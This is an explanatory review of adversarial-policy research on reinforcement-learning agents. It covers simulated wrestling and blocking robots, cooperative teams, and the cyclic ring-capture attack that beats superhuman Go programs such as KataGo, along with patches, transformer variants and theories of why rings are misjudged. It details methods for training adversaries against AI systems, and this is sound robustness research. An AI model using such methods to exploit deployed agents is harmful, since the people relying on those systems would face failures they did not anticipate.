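The gradient-sign attack gets stronger as the number of inputs grows, so Gleave and colleagues expected an adversary to do better when it controls more of what the victim sees. In Sumo, a humanoid's joint positions supply 24 of its opponent's inputs, while an ant's supply 15. Adversaries won at most 12% of games between ants, compared with 44% to 87% of games between humanoids.

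But ants have four legs and a low centre of mass, so they are also much harder to knock off balance. Gleave acknowledged this problem to Filan, who suggested separating the two effects by matching an ant against a humanoid. Gleave also suspected that an attack would be hard in a very simple environment where the adversary could control only an x and a y coordinate.

Two years later, *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lim and Soh, 2022) demonstrated an attack in almost the same setting. A robot had to carry two boxes to a cart while a simulated human walked on the far side of a road that neither could cross. The robot received the exact position of everything. The human's position was irrelevant to the task, but the robot's network never learned to ignore it.

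The robots scored close to the maximum of 6 when the human moved at random. Against trained adversaries, average scores fell by up to 126%. Scores can drop below zero because each step carries a small penalty. In a typical failure, the human loitered in a corner and the robot froze for the rest of the episode. Attacks therefore don't require high-dimensional input, although it may still make them easier.

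The likely reason is that the robots had rarely seen a human in a corner during training, because a human taking random steps stays near the middle of the area. Lim and Soh trained new robots alongside a human that walked 5 to 15 steps in one direction before turning, which covered far more ground. The effect disappeared, and the new robots averaged at least 5.27 against every adversary. This remedy is easy in a small flat area, but nobody could train a humanoid on every possible arrangement of its opponent's 24 joint coordinates.

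### Why self-play missed the weakness

Self-play is supposed to find and remove weaknesses like these, because each agent trains against an opponent that is trying to beat it. If the runner and its normal blocker had reached a Nash equilibrium, the blocker could have gained nothing by changing its policy. But the adversary won 86% of its games against the runner, while the normal blocker won 47%, so the runner and normal blocker hadn't reached an equilibrium.

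Gleave told Filan that the team took a normal opponent, which already won many of its games, and trained it further against the frozen victim, but it didn't improve. Only adversaries that started from random weights found the exploit. The two self-play agents had reached a point where small changes no longer helped either of them, even though a very different policy would have won far more often.

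An agent and its training partner can also share a blind spot, in which case training doesn't push either one to fix it. In symmetric games the partner is a copy of the agent, so it has the same blind spots. Gleave expected that training against a varied population of opponents would help. He also suspected that his method misses some exploits, because an adversary starting from random weights loses nearly every game and gets very little reward to learn from.

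### Other victims and retrained victims

Lim and Soh tested whether attacks transfer between agents by training five robots from different random seeds and pairing each with adversaries trained against the others. Attacks often transferred, but unevenly. One adversary, trained against the fourth robot, lowered the third robot's average score by 6.05, which pushed it below zero. It also harmed the second robot more than one of the adversaries trained against that robot did. All five robots had the same algorithm, network design and training partner, so a shared gap in their training would explain the pattern.

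An attacker who can't practise on the victim could train against a similar agent and then use the same attack on the victim. Gleave and colleagues suggest training against an imitation of the victim, or buying a copy of a product such as a self-driving car and resetting it whenever it adapts.

A retrained agent is another kind of related victim. Gleave and colleagues trained the runner for 20 million more steps, with half of the games against the adversary and half against a normal blocker. The adversary's win rate fell from 86% to 11%. *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (Gleave, 2020) reports only a small loss of skill against the normal blocker. But when the team repeated the attack on the retrained runner, a new adversary, which trips the runner up, won 88% of games.

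Gleave takes the change of tactics as a sign that retraining made the runner meaningfully more robust, since the second adversary had to interfere physically. But measured by win rate, the runner was no harder to exploit than before. The new adversary also won 76% of games against the original runner, which had never faced this kind of opponent. The second weakness was therefore probably there before retraining, and the first search probably missed it because it stopped at an easier exploit.

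The mix of games used in retraining also matters. In *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) retrained a runner using only games against an adversary. The runner then beat that adversary more than 95% of the time but won only 16% of games against a normal blocker. Guo and colleagues included normal games in retraining, and their runner's win rate against a normal opponent fell only from 60% to 59%.

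### Were the victims just weak?

The kicker lost most of its shootouts against a normal goalie, and the runner won only about half of its races. Gleave told Filan that the robots were "not about to win the World Cup" and that the team had not attacked any truly state-of-the-art policy. The team also listed as limitations that all the games came from one collection, all the victims had trained by self-play, and an adversary's actions very directly affected what the victim saw.

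The headline win rates also come from the best of five adversaries. Wu, Guo and colleagues ran the same attack on You Shall Not Pass eight times and got an average win rate of just over 50%, hardly better than a normal blocker. They attribute the gap between this and the headline 86% to the choice of initial states, but picking the best run would also produce a gap. An attacker needs only one successful adversary, so 86% is a fair measure of the danger to this runner, but the average better shows how reliably the method works.

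The later attack on a superhuman Go program answers the objection. It beat an agent whose strength against top humans is well established, using an adversary that ordinary players can beat. The victim also used tree search, which Gleave had expected to make attacks much harder because the adversary would have to fool a victim that had already seen the consequences of a bad move. The result doesn't show whether physical robots fail in the same way, since a real robot has noisy sensors and a body that no simulator matches exactly. Testing that would require training an adversary in simulation and then running it against a real robot.

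### Attacks that use a model of the victim

PPO rewards an adversary for winning but gives it no hint about where the victim is weak. Wu, Guo and colleagues added one. While the adversary trains, it also learns a network that imitates the victim's policy and another that predicts what the victim will see next. Together these estimate how the victim would respond if the adversary moved differently, and training adds a bonus:

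bonus = size of the change in the victim's action − size of the change in its observation

The bonus favours small movements by the adversary that provoke large reactions from the victim. The method gives the bonus more weight when it estimates that the victim's action depends strongly on the part of its input that describes the adversary.

The new attack won about 60% of games on average in You Shall Not Pass, compared with 50% for plain PPO, and reached 50% after 11 million steps instead of 20 million. In a simulated Pong game, it won 100% of games, compared with 90% for plain PPO. Most of the benefit came from the attention estimate, because fixed weights for the bonus gave a win rate of about 50% and random ones about 40%. Giving the adversary the victim's real network instead of the imitation made almost no difference, so hiding the weights would have offered little protection. The attack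 assumes that the adversary knows what the victim observes and does. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) also trains an imitation of the victim, but feeds its predictions of the victim's next moves directly into the adversary's input. It updates both networks as the games go on.

Guo and colleagues changed the goal instead. In many games one player's gain isn't exactly the other's loss, because agents also earn rewards along the way or share a penalty for a draw. An adversary can then increase its own reward without hurting the victim. Their method maximises the difference between the two players' values,

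V_adversary(s) − V_victim(s)

which requires knowing the victim's rewards but not its observations or its network. In a strictly zero-sum game this is equivalent to the original attack. In the strategy game StarCraft II, where agents collect many intermediate rewards, it raised the adversary's win rate from 31% to 98%.

Confusing the victim can explain only part of the StarCraft adversary's success, and the adversary may also have won by playing well. The victim won or drew only 2% of games against it normally, and 24% when blindfolded. The victim could still play without seeing its opponent, since it won or drew 98% of blindfolded games against the PPO adversary.

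In Sumo Ants, an adversary trained with the same method exploited a flaw in the rules. A wrestler that falls off the arena without touching its opponent gets a draw, so the adversary learned to jump off, and won or drew about 88% of games. Blindfolding the victim made no difference. Guo and colleagues found that adversaries exploiting the rules transferred better to other victims than those that confused the victim, in tests that varied only training settings and initial states. We should expect this, because jumping off the arena works whatever network the opponent has.

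Retraining against a stronger adversary also made the victim more robust. A StarCraft victim retrained against the PPO adversary won or drew 87% of games against that adversary but only 4% against the stronger one. A victim retrained against the stronger adversary won or drew 99% of games against the PPO adversary and 89% against the stronger one.

More recent methods look for the moments when an attack will do the most damage. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how an attacker can use explanations of a policy to attack it, for instance by using EDGE to identify the critical time steps in an episode. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines the search for critical states with large language models.

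### Attacks on cooperating teams

Agents that work as a team depend on each other, which gives an attacker more weaknesses to exploit. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents attacks that alter what team members observe. Earlier attackers usually trained a substitute policy and relied on their attacks transferring from it to the real team, which requires at least a record of the team's observations and actions. The new attacks don't use a substitute. One of them, Misalign, exploits the fact that teammates coordinate better when they receive consistent information. The attacks were effective in tests covering 22 tasks.

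Other attackers take over members of a team. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* discusses one such attack, Adversarial Minority Influence, in which a few controlled agents try to sway the majority towards behaviour the attacker has chosen. The paper objects that the team may fail just because it has lost a useful member. In the paper's own experiments, making one teammate act at random was enough to raise the failure rate severely. In You Shall Not Pass, by contrast, a random opponent almost never beat the runner, so random play could not explain the adversary's wins. An attack on a team therefore has to do more damage than a random teammate before its success is strong evidence of manipulation.

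## How were superhuman Go programs beaten?

The simulated runners and kickers were not especially good at their games and acted without looking ahead. The best Go programs are far stronger than any human and simulate many continuations before each move. Wang and colleagues nevertheless trained an adversary that won 97.3% of its games against one of them, KataGo, running at a superhuman setting. The adversary plays at a beginner's level but wins by capturing one large group of stones that KataGo could easily have saved.

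### The rules that matter here

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of the same colour that are adjacent along the lines form a group, and the empty intersections next to the group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the group comes off the board.

A group that encloses two separate holes, called eyes, is alive, because the opponent would have to fill both to capture it, and a stone placed in either one would have no liberties. A group is dead if its owner can no longer save it, even if its stones are still on the board.

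A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Each side then scores its stones plus the empty points that only its stones enclose, and White gets a bonus (6.5 points in these experiments) for moving second. Human players first agree which stones are dead and remove them. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, which are standard for computers, dead stones stay on the board, so a few of them in a large area can prevent the other side from scoring any of the empty points around them. Wang and colleagues used a slightly milder version, which first removes opposing stones from areas that are provably safe.

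### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo, which David Wu published in 2019, was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang and colleagues attacked it. Like AlphaZero, it has a network that proposes moves (the policy) and estimates the chance of winning (the value), and a tree search that combines the two.

Each visit of the search walks down the tree of moves examined so far, adds one new position and records the network's estimate for it. At each of its own turns in the tree, KataGo follows the move with the highest score:

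score = average value + α × policy probability × √N / (1 + n)

Here N is the number of visits to all moves from that position, n is the number of visits to this move, and α sets how much the search explores. The first term favours moves that have turned out well, and the second favours moves that the policy gives high probability but the search has rarely tried. On the opponent's turns, the search uses the same network to look for the moves that are worst for KataGo. When the search has used all its visits, KataGo usually plays the most visited move.

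KataGo trains by self-play, much like AlphaZero, but it also learns to predict which side will own each point. Learning this speeds up training, but KataGo doesn't use the predictions to choose moves. Wu hand-coded some extra inputs to cover known weaknesses, such as ladders, in which one player chases a group diagonally across the board.

Wang and colleagues estimate that the network they attacked plays at the level of a weak professional when it uses no search, and better than any human when it uses more than about 128 search visits per move. At 512 visits, they put it more than 600 rating points above the top human, which implies it would win about 97% of games against that player. The estimate depends on a chain of matches between programs, anchored to an older program that won all 20 of its games against four top professionals.

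### Training an opponent for one program

Wang and colleagues had gray-box access to KataGo. They adapted KataGo's training method by changing whom the learner plays, how it searches, and how strong its opponents are.

In ordinary self-play, a program learns from both sides of every game. In victim-play, the adversary plays against a frozen copy of KataGo and learns only from its own turns, so that it learns to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

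A self-play program's search assumes that its opponent chooses moves as it does. That assumption would predict KataGo's moves poorly, so at each of KataGo's turns in the tree, the adversary's search runs KataGo's network and samples a move from its policy. This models KataGo almost exactly when KataGo plays without search, but underestimates it when it searches. A perfect model would repeat KataGo's whole search at every such turn. With 600 visits for the adversary and 4,096 for KataGo, that could take about 2.5 million visits for a single move, so Wang and colleagues used the model without search for most of their work.

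Like the robot adversaries, this one started with random weights and at first had little to learn from, because it would have lost almost every game to a strong KataGo. It therefore trained on a curriculum of progressively stronger opponents, using networks that KataGo's developers had released from throughout its training. The adversary began against an early network and moved to a stronger one once it won more than half its games. In the later of the two attacks, the curriculum then raised the amount of search in steps, up to 131,072 visits. The adversary also learned from lost games by predicting which player would own each point on the board.

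### Winning by getting KataGo to pass

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. According to *Pass attack*, a page on the project's website, the adversary secures one corner and scatters weak stones across the rest of the board, which it leaves to KataGo. KataGo could easily capture most of these stones, but it passes first. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game. The adversary scores its corner, while KataGo gets no points for territory where the weak stones remain.

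In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its last move, it always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% and predicted an average winning margin of about 135 points, but one move later it lost by an average of 86 points.

A little search largely stopped this attack. When KataGo had 8 visits per move, an adversary that modelled its search exactly still won 88% of games, but at 16 visits the adversary won only 8%. Search probably helps because it can consider the adversary passing in reply to KataGo's pass. Two consecutive passes end the game, so the search uses the true score instead of the network's estimate.

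Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, objected that this attack exploits an unusual way of scoring, because players would normally remove dead stones first. They argued that the adversary loses under realistic scoring. Wang and colleagues replied that KataGo had trained under these rules more often than under any other set, received the rules as an input, and had its optional human-style passing features switched off. KataGo therefore failed at the game it was set to play, but this is weak evidence about its skill at fighting over stones, which is what people usually mean by playing Go well.

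### A patch and a second attack

Wang and colleagues then patched KataGo so that it could pass only when all its remaining legal moves lay inside its own provably safe territory. The patch had little effect on its strength, and the patched KataGo won 461 of 1,000 games against the original at 2,048 visits. The passing adversary lost every test game against the patched version.

Repeating the attack on the patched program produced a different adversary, which wins by capturing a ring of stones. These wins don't depend on the scoring rules, because the captured stones are removed from the board. At 4,096 visits, the adversary wins slightly more often against the original KataGo (97.3%) than against the patched version it trained on (95.7%), so the patch didn't create the weakness.

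The patch created another weakness. In a seki, a standoff between two groups, whoever plays first loses stones, so both sides should leave it alone. Patched KataGo sometimes had to play there because it wasn't allowed to pass. An adversary that started from the weights of an early KataGo network learned to set up such standoffs, but it lost to the unpatched program.

### One game, move by move

Kellin Pelrine, an expert Go player on the team, annotated a typical game in *Game analysis* on the project's website. The patched KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move against an earlier version of the ring-building adversary.

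White's first moves were so poor that by move 9 KataGo, playing Black, estimated its chance of winning at above 90%. According to Pelrine, a strong human would also have had a large advantage. At move 20, White began building a small square block of stones in one quarter of the board. By normal judgement the block was dead. Elsewhere White stayed near the edges and let Black dominate the centre, which Pelrine suspects made KataGo more likely to ignore later moves there.

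At move 74, White started to use the "dead" block, which Black's stones were surrounding. Over the next hundred or so moves, White surrounded those stones from outside. Black's stones formed a ring, with White's stones inside and outside it. Such a ring is called a cyclic group, and the strategy is called a cyclic attack.

Black could have saved the ring and won by a huge margin until White's move 189 made escape impossible. Pelrine thinks someone who had played for only a few months might have found a saving move. The game went on for 109 moves after move 189, and White won by 83.5 points.

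### Why more search helps without curing the problem

The adversary's win rate falls as KataGo searches more. Wang and colleagues report these results for the final cyclic adversary, which itself used only 600 visits per move, against the unpatched program:

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
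| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The last two figures are rough. A result of 72% over 50 games is compatible with a true rate from about 58% to 84%, so the last tenfold increase may not have helped at all. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move even on a high-end home computer.

Pelrine tested the effect of longer searches on ten positions from games KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits, each taken from the last point where it could still have won. KataGo's top choice was a winning move in two of the ten at 5,000 visits, five at 50,000 and eight at 500,000. More search therefore helps KataGo evaluate the danger more accurately, and doesn't only make it less likely to form rings.

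But the search depends on the network it is meant to correct. Suppose the network's favourite move has a policy probability of 0.9 and an average value of 0.95. The move that matters has a probability of 0.001 and a provisional value of 0.75, because the search hasn't tried it yet. With α at 1, the formula above gives the favourite about 0.95 + 0.9/√N and the other move 0.75 + 0.001√N, so the search first tries the move that matters after about 42,000 visits. Even then, the network may misjudge the positions that follow until the simulated moves get close to the capture.

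The adversary also learned to set traps that take longer to close. In 25 of its wins against KataGo at lower search, the fastest capture came an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to win, compared with 8.4 moves in 25 wins against KataGo at ten million visits. If each turn offers three plausible moves, looking two moves further multiplies the number of continuations to examine by nine.

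Wang and colleagues took five positions from games KataGo had lost at a million search visits and had it search each position with a billion. It still chose a losing move in all five. An unlimited search would find the right move, but no practical amount of search has been shown to do so reliably.

Finding the cyclic attack took about 14% as much compute as training KataGo, or roughly 2,200 days on a single V100 graphics processor. Much of that compute was used to run KataGo's searches during the adversary's training games. An earlier version of the adversary, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's compute, already won 94% of games against the patched program at 4,096 visits. The strategy is much easier to reuse than to discover, since human players have learned it from game records and beaten several programs with it.

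### Why human amateurs beat the adversary

Tony Wang, a member of the team and a Go novice, beat the cyclic adversary by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another, according to the website's *Human games* page. He beat the passing adversary by more than 250 points in both of their games. The team also put the cyclic adversary on a public Go server, where it played over 2,300 games in a month and settled at about 17 kyu, a novice's rank.

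These defeats follow from the adversary's training, which only required it to beat KataGo. It could give away most of the board in the opening, as long as KataGo later failed to save the ring. A human who notices the threat saves the ring and keeps the lead. The adversary has no other way to win, and more search doesn't help it find one. Against KataGo at 4,096 visits, it did best with 128 to 600 visits of its own, and more brought no improvement.

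When the adversary played humans, its search still used KataGo's network to predict their moves, so it planned for KataGo's moves rather than theirs. Wang and colleagues didn't test a better model of human play, but they expect it wouldn't have helped much, because the adversary already does much worse against some other versions of KataGo.

The adversary also loses games to KataGo because its model of its opponent is wrong. Pelrine studied ten of the adversary's losses to a searching KataGo. In four, the adversary could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn, but let the ring escape. In some of these positions, its search had assumed that KataGo wouldn't defend. In the other six losses, KataGo broke out of the encirclement, often with moves that also made sense as routine ways to finish a won game, so it may have survived some of these attacks without recognising them.

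### What goes wrong inside the network

KataGo usually puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of a game it goes on to lose, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. The estimate can also swing back and forth. In one game at 4,096 visits, *Game analysis* records it at 91% at move 248, below 1% at move 250, above 99% at move 254, below 1% at move 266, 99% at move 268, and below 1% at move 272, just before the adversary took the group. The adversary's estimates changed much more slowly.

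David Wu has suggested that KataGo misjudges ring-shaped groups because its convolutional network passes information between neighbouring points, one layer at a time. In a ring, information about liberties can travel all the way round, back to where it started. If the network can't distinguish these liberties from new ones, it will count them again and rate the group as very safe. Rings are rare in normal play, so self-play would seldom correct the mistake.

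Some of the evidence fits this idea. The adversary wins only on boards of at least 12 by 12, the same boards on which it builds rings. But the adversary's training history suggests that KataGo misjudges other large groups too. Partway through training, the adversary beat a KataGo that played without search by capturing large groups that were short of liberties, most of which weren't rings. That version of the adversary won almost no games when KataGo used 4,096 visits of search. Rings may be special because KataGo still misjudges them when it searches.

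Wang and colleagues also looked for the error inside the network. They built pairs of positions that differed by one or two stones, with a complete ring in one and a broken ring in the other. The change had almost no effect on the score and did not alter which groups were alive or which moves were best, so a network that judged the positions correctly should have responded to both in much the same way.

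In one pair, the network's activations were fairly similar up to layer 25 of about 40. At layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels (each a map of the board that the layer computes) differed across the whole board. The same channels stood out in the other pairs, and also when Wang and colleagues kept the position fixed and compared the network with a later one that had trained on ring positions. When they moved a stone in a position whose ring was already broken, the channels showed nothing unusual.

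These channels clearly respond to rings, but they may only pass on a mistake made earlier. Wang and colleagues point out that the later network starts to diverge well before layer 26, most noticeably from around layer 21. The experiment only compared activations. A stronger test would be to alter those channels during a game and see whether KataGo then saves its stones.

### Two other attacks on Go programs

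Timbers and colleagues, who had measured exploitability in poker, attacked copies of AlphaZero with a very similar method, also training against a fixed program and using that program's policy to predict its moves during search. Their adversary won roughly 20% and 40% of games against two versions of AlphaZero that used 800 simulations per move. Starting the adversary against AlphaZero with a single simulation and raising the number in steps increased its win rate to around 90%. Wang and colleagues read the graph of these results differently, as showing win rates of 90% without search and 65% at 800 simulations.

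The version of AlphaZero that was harder to exploit was also weaker, winning 23% of games against the other version. A developer who chose between them by their head-to-head results would have picked the more exploitable one.

Timbers and colleagues began this work before the KataGo attack, but the strength of the agent they attacked is less certain. Wang and colleagues estimated it in three ways, with results ranging from roughly the top 300 human players to slightly superhuman. KataGo, by contrast, is clearly superhuman at ten million visits.

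Lan and colleagues altered the board instead of training an opponent. They took positions from recorded games and added one or two stones that made no real difference, such as a stone deep inside one side's territory. They used a strong KataGo with 800 simulations to check that each added stone changed the chance of winning by no more than 10 percentage points. The attack succeeded if the target program then misjudged who was winning or chose a move that lost the game.

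With two added stones, the networks of four Go programs, playing without search, chose a losing move in at least one position in over 90% of games. Search again helped, but against KataGo with 50 simulations the attack still produced a losing move in 68% of games and a badly wrong estimate in 58%, though the test used only 19 games. Amateur players who checked a sample of the mistakes could confirm all of those made without search but only 70% of those made with it, which tended to be subtler.

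Many of the bad moves occurred because the network takes the order of recent moves as an input and relies heavily on the last one. An irrelevant stone can therefore cause it to neglect an urgent fight. When Lan and colleagues averaged the policy over two orderings of the same moves, the success rate of the one-stone attack on KataGo's network fell from 84% to 58%. This weakness appears to be separate from the trouble with rings, which develops over a hundred moves or more and doesn't depend on a misleading last move.

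Wang and colleagues object that the altered positions are unrealistic, because the move history implies that KataGo chose a pointless move. An attacker who could force KataGo to make a particular move would have easier ways to win, such as making it resign. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they had no way to steer a program into the positions they found. The cyclic adversary, by contrast, starts from an empty board and gets KataGo into a losing position using only its own legal moves.

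## Do other Go programs, network designs and games share the weakness?

Wang and colleagues trained their cyclic adversary against KataGo alone. When they ran it unchanged against two other superhuman programs, it won only a few percent of its games, mostly because its training had fitted it so closely to KataGo. People who learned the strategy have since beaten both of those programs and several others, so the flaw is not peculiar to KataGo.

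### The same adversary against other programs

The two other programs were Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, which both follow AlphaZero's training recipe. Wang and colleagues let Leela Zero use up to 40,000 visits per move and ELF OpenGo 80,000. With 80,000 visits, even a weaker version of ELF OpenGo could consistently beat top professionals. The adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). With so few wins, the difference between the two programs could easily be due to chance.

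Even a 3.5% win rate is far higher than expected for a player this weak, as a member of the team pointed out in the comments on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, a 2023 blog post about the attack. A player who won 3.5% of games against the top-ranked human would be among the 250 best in the world, whereas this adversary loses to amateurs. It won these games the same way it beats KataGo, by capturing a ring of stones, so both programs must have some form of the weakness.

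The adversary probably wins so rarely because its search still predicts KataGo's moves, as it did against humans. The team left this unchanged because modelling the other programs would have taken a lot of software work, and they weren't sure it would help. The programs' styles also differ, so some may happen to form rings less often. David Wu, KataGo's developer, thinks style matters less than the adversary having trained against KataGo and never against the others.

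Training an attack against one network can make it less effective against others, even in the same family. For much of its training, the earlier passing adversary won over 90% of games against both the latest KataGo network and an older one. By the end, it still beat the latest network almost every time, but its win rate against the older one had fallen to about 22%.

Wu also tested for the weakness without an adversary. He gave positions containing large rings to Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo (another independent version of AlphaZero) and looked at the moves and winning chances their networks produced. All three badly misjudged the positions, just as KataGo does. This test avoids the hard part of an unchanged attack, which is getting an unfamiliar program to build the ring.

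### People who learned the strategy

Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then played the strategy himself without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against a customised KataGo that was the strongest bot available on the KGS Go server at the time. He then gave it head starts of three, five and nine stones, and won each time. According to Wang and colleagues, a human professional with a nine-stone head start would almost never lose to anyone.

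Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move. Against Leela Zero, his group that would end up inside the ring was in place by move 61. At move 95 he passed up a safe connection to start surrounding the ring from outside, and he finished by move 156. Leela Zero could still have saved itself by capturing one of the surrounding groups, but it didn't respond in time and resigned after move 199.

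A person who understands the aim of the cyclic attack can adjust when the program replies unexpectedly, while the trained adversary learned only what worked against KataGo. A strong human can also play well enough on the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. Other players have since used cyclic attacks to beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt. Because FineArt is closed-source, the win against it shows that an attacker can learn the strategy on a public program and use it against one whose network they can't run.

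A recent match helps compare the exploit with ordinary skill. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, one of the world's best professionals, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone head start, reportedly without using the cyclic attack. Using the attack, Pelrine beat a KataGo bot after giving it nine stones. The comparison is rough because the two versions of KataGo were years apart and their settings differed. Shin's win is evidence about KataGo's strength in normal play, but it is little evidence about whether KataGo still misjudges rings.

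### Does the network count liberties in a circle?

The open-source programs in these tests all use convolutional networks, and FineArt probably does too. Wu's idea that KataGo counts a ring's liberties more than once is based on this design. In his comments on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, he suggests that the network might pass running totals along the stones of a group, one step per layer. For example, if the total arriving from the east is three and a stone has one liberty of its own, the network would pass a total of four on to the west.

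This method works for any group that doesn't loop back on itself. In a row of 20 stones that each have one liberty, the total reaching the western end is 19, and the last stone adds its own to give the correct count of 20. If the same stones form a ring, the total has no end to stop at. After 40 layers it has gone round twice and reached 40, and the totals travelling the other way grow in the same way.

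Wu compares this to a common programming mistake, in which a program explores a set of connected points without recording where it has already been. The code is shorter and works on branching shapes, but it fails on loops. The correct method would similarly use more of KataGo's capacity. Wu estimates that large, vulnerable rings occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games, so learning the correct method would improve the network's training results very little. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, are no problem because they are common and a few layers can cover the whole shape.

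The best evidence for this explanation is that KataGo stopped misjudging positions when Wu edited them to break the ring while keeping the inner group surrounded. Whether most of the ring's liberties were inside or outside made no difference. The post's objection was that KataGo can solve simpler problems involving liberties inside a group. Wu replied that those problems contain no large ring, so his explanation predicts that KataGo will solve them.

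Wu was more than 70% confident that the explanation was broadly right, but he had not observed the network counting this way. He also said he had no idea whether a transformer would do better, since nobody he knew had tried one in Go.

### A program without convolutional layers

Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional layers with a vision transformer, which divides the board into patches of two by two points. A transformer relates distant patches directly, so it doesn't have to pass a count from stone to stone. The researchers kept KataGo's inputs and output layers and used a similar training recipe. The program learned only from self-play, so it couldn't have copied the mistake from a convolutional program's games.

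The transformer was slower to train than a convolutional network and weaker for the same amount of computation. Tseng and colleagues estimate that it is superhuman at 65,536 visits per move. At that setting it won two of three games against professionals, according to the project's page *Vision transformer*. It lost the other after misplaying a complicated opening sequence called the flying dagger. Early versions of KataGo had the same weakness until its developer added positions from the sequence to its training. The transformer trained without those positions and had the weakness again. This second, unrelated failure suggests that a new architecture doesn't by itself fix the weaknesses that self-play tends to leave.

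The original cyclic adversary won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits, close to its result against ELF OpenGo. Retraining the adversary for 409 GPU-days raised its win rate to 78% at 65,536 visits, compared with the 563 GPU-days spent training the transformer. Pelrine also beat the transformer at 65,536 visits, playing a cyclic attack himself. He found it the easiest of the four attacks he replicated by hand for the study.

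The retrained adversary builds smaller groups inside the ring and fills the board more densely, but it still wins by capturing rings. To test whether it was exploiting something specific to transformers, Tseng and colleagues ran it against a small convolutional program they had trained from scratch for comparison. That program was also highly vulnerable, even though the adversary had never trained against it. Both programs became vulnerable early in training and remained vulnerable as they improved. The convolutional program became vulnerable at a lower playing strength, so a transformer may be slightly more robust than a convolutional program of equal skill.

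The transformer was still vulnerable on small boards, which suggests that the weakness isn't only due to its having too few layers (16) to analyse a ring that spans the board. The retrained adversary often beat it on 13-by-13 boards, and Tseng and colleagues built an 11-by-11 position that it misjudged badly. Black was winning, yet at 512 visits the program estimated White's chance of winning at 79.9% on average. Swapping one stone to break the ring lowered the estimate to 1.7%. More search also helped, lowering the estimate for the original position to 6.5% at 2,048 visits. Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would solve the problem.

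They conclude that convolutional networks are not the cause of the weakness. The experiment shows that a program can have the weakness without convolutional layers, but Wu could still be right about how convolutional networks misjudge rings. A transformer can combine distant information, but training may not teach it to do so correctly, so it could learn a similarly faulty rule for judging groups by another route.

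### A network that mixes both designs

A hybrid network did better in a narrower test. In *ResTNet*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) placed transformer blocks between groups of convolutional blocks. They used a million games between strong human amateurs to train this network and a purely convolutional one with the same number of blocks. They then had each network play the cyclic adversary 30 times from each of 24 positions, which came from games the adversary had played and already contained a ring.

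The attack succeeded in 70.4% of games against the convolutional network and 23.9% against the hybrid. The hybrid did better from all 24 positions, but the attack's success rate against it still ranged from 0% to 50%. The networks also predicted who would own each point at the end of the game, from −1 for White to 1 for Black. The average squared error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for the hybrid. Predicting 0, or "undecided", everywhere would give an error of about 1, so the hybrid's predictions were on average no better than undecided and the convolutional network's were confidently wrong.

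These results may look more encouraging than those for the pure transformer, but the two experiments measured different things:

| | Vision transformer | ResTNet hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from | Its own self-play | Human games |
| Games against the adversary began from | An empty board | Positions with a ring already in place |
| Original adversary's success rate | 2.5% | 23.9% |
| Retrained adversary's success rate | 78% | Not tested |

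The 2.5% and 23.9% figures can't be compared directly, because an adversary that starts from an empty board must first get its opponent to form a ring. More importantly, nobody retrained the adversary against ResTNet, and the transformer looked almost immune before the adversary was retrained against it.

Mixing the designs seems to make a stronger player. A later version of the work, *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024), compares six-block networks on a 9-by-9 board. Against a set of KataGo networks, the best hybrid won 60.8% of games, the purely convolutional network 54.6% and the pure transformer 39.9%. The hybrid may therefore resist the attack partly because it plays better in general, though its lower error on rings suggests that it also evaluates them better.

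### Which causes remain possible?

Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the most likely remaining cause, because an agent's copies are unlikely to expose its weaknesses. Every superhuman program in these tests learned mainly by self-play, which is consistent with their explanation.

The convolutional network in the ResTNet experiment complicates this account. It learned from human games, without self-play, and was still confidently wrong about rings. It was also much weaker than KataGo, so some of its losses may have been due to ordinary bad play, but its errors suggest that self-play isn't necessary for the weakness. Large, vulnerable rings are rare in both human games and self-play, so a rule that fails on them adds very little to a network's training error.

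Wu reported some evidence that rarity in the training data matters. KataGo began playing a few tenths of a percent of its self-play games from positions with rings, and within two months its evaluations of many such positions had changed dramatically, although later attacks showed that the weakness remained. Rarity and network design could also act together. Another commenter on the post argued that a network that can't easily learn the general rule may learn only to avoid the traps it has met, so an opponent can set the same trap elsewhere on the board.

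The transformer shared KataGo's inputs, some of which are hand-coded, so a fault in those inputs could explain why both fail. This is unlikely, because Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo also misjudge rings and don't use KataGo's hand-coded inputs. Tseng and colleagues also leave open the possibility that the fault lies with deep learning in general, which is much harder to test. A more practical experiment would train convolutional and transformer networks on the same games and vary only how often rings appear. If both designs needed to see rings equally often before judging them correctly, the data would matter more than the architecture.

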